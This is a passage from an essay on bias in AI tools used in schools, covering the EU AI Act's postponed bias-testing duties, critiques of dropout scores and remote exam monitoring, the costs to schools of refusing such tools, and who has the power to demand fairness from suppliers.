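Makers of high-risk systems will have to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and prevent or correct them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table, partly because the technical standards were late. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026).

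Products already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their makers change the design significantly. But systems intended for public authorities, which probably include many state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030. The rules for education therefore have no measured results yet, and won't for some time.

Testing for bias can conflict with leaving out sensitive data. A company can't tell whether its marking tool is harsher on Roma children unless it knows which children are Roma. According to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amended Act lets makers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to find and correct serious bias. They must show that anonymous or synthetic data would not be enough, and delete the sensitive data afterwards. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that this permission does not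 oblige anyone to test for bias. Only makers of high-risk systems have that duty.

Many classroom products may escape the duty. The Commission excludes from the rules a product that adjusts materials and pace for students with dyslexia or autism, because it is not meant for grading or assessment, even though *Annex III* covers systems whose results steer a student's learning, which seems to describe any adaptive platform. The same reasoning would probably exclude a tool that only comments on drafts, although the essay audit found that such comments varied with a student's race. The Commission's examples don't include a dropout score like Wisconsin's.

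A school can ask for more than the law requires. It can refuse to sign until the supplier shows separate results for poorer students, or make payment depend on those results. But even a good test only helps the school decide what to buy. If every product on sale has the same gap in results, the school has to buy one anyway or go without.

### A fair test of an unfair practice

Madaio and colleagues think that most research on biased AI in education starts too late because it compares a tool's accuracy across groups and assumes that the tool is good for students if it works equally well for everyone. They trace this approach to standardised tests such as the SAT, the American college entrance exam. Older tests included questions that assumed knowledge of polo and regattas. Test makers learned to check questions for differences between groups, but rarely asked how the test defined ability or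 whom it might harm when it worked as intended.

Remote exam monitoring is one of the clearest examples for critics who doubt that better design is enough. The software watches students through a webcam and flags unusual behaviour as possible cheating. Even if a company made its face detection equally accurate for every race, the software would still treat one way of sitting an exam as normal and cast suspicion on students with a disability or a child to look after.

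They make a similar argument about scores that predict dropout. The records behind these scores come from decades of unequal schooling, and a label can change how teachers treat a child, so an accurate score may help cause the dropout it predicts. They conclude that some systems can't be fixed by redesign and should not be built. They offer no list of remedies because they think neat solutions would undermine the argument.

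A legal duty to test for bias would not have stopped England's calculated grades, because the calculation had already passed Ofqual's own test. People objected to it because a student's grade depended on her school's past results.

Madaio and colleagues criticised software that labels students as bored, confused or frustrated and then tries to move them into a better state. Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers emotions in schools, however accurate it is, except for medical or safety reasons.

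Their claim that design can't remove some injustices resembles Winner's claim that some technologies are inherently political. One good counterexample would refute their claim for a whole class of systems. The New York colleges' placement algorithm is a counterexample for models that learn from unequal records, since it narrowed most gaps anyway. The argument is stronger for particular practices, such as remote exam monitoring, than for prediction in general.

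### What refusal costs

When a school drops a system, the decisions it made usually go back to whoever made them before. In Florida's gifted programme, those were parents and teachers, who had missed many poor children. In England in 2020, they were teachers, whose grades were no more equal than the calculated ones.

Madaio and colleagues could answer that this comparison takes the existing practice for granted, when it may be better to change the practice. A district could offer advanced work to everyone instead of selecting some children for a gifted programme. That is a fair goal, but children who are seven this year will go through school under the current system.

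Refusing a tool is easier when nobody has to make the decision it supports. After the government cancelled exams, universities still needed some way to choose students, so refusing one flawed method meant accepting another. No school has to score a child's emotions, and a school loses very little by refusing to. Dropout warnings fall in between. Counsellors must decide whom to see first, but a state could use a list of struggling schools to decide where to send money, without scoring each child.

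If Dock School turns down a maths platform, its classes without a permanent teacher still have none. But a cheap program may make it easier for a government to leave those teaching posts empty. Schechtman and colleagues warn that colleges that adopt algorithms to save on staff are unlikely to match Georgia State's results.

### Who can demand a change

A large district has the buying power to influence a supplier. It can also check the supplier's claims, which a small school usually can't. Suppose a warning system wrongly flags 15% of poor students who will graduate and 10% of better-off ones. A school with 100 future graduates in each group would measure that five-point gap with a margin of error of about nine points, so its records could easily show no gap or a gap in the opposite direction. A district with 10,000 in each group would have a margin of about one point.

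A hundred such schools would have to pool their records to match the district. A state or exam regulator could run the test once and publish the result for all of them.

Parents have even less power, as the petitioners in Lower Merion found, but they may do better through a regulator. Under the amended AI Act, bodies that enforce discrimination law can obtain the documentation that companies must keep. For a high-risk product, those documents might reveal why the builder designed it as it did, which researchers studying Strobe Maths could not find out. English schools are outside the EU, so they would benefit only if the company sold them the same version.

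Public pressure has sometimes worked faster than any of these. Wisconsin paused its scores within six months of The Markup's investigation, and students in England got the calculated grades withdrawn in four days. Those students and everyone they knew could compare the grades they received with the ones they had expected. A student who gets a simpler physics explanation because the software identifies her as poor can't see the explanations other students get, so she is unlikely to know there is anything to protest.
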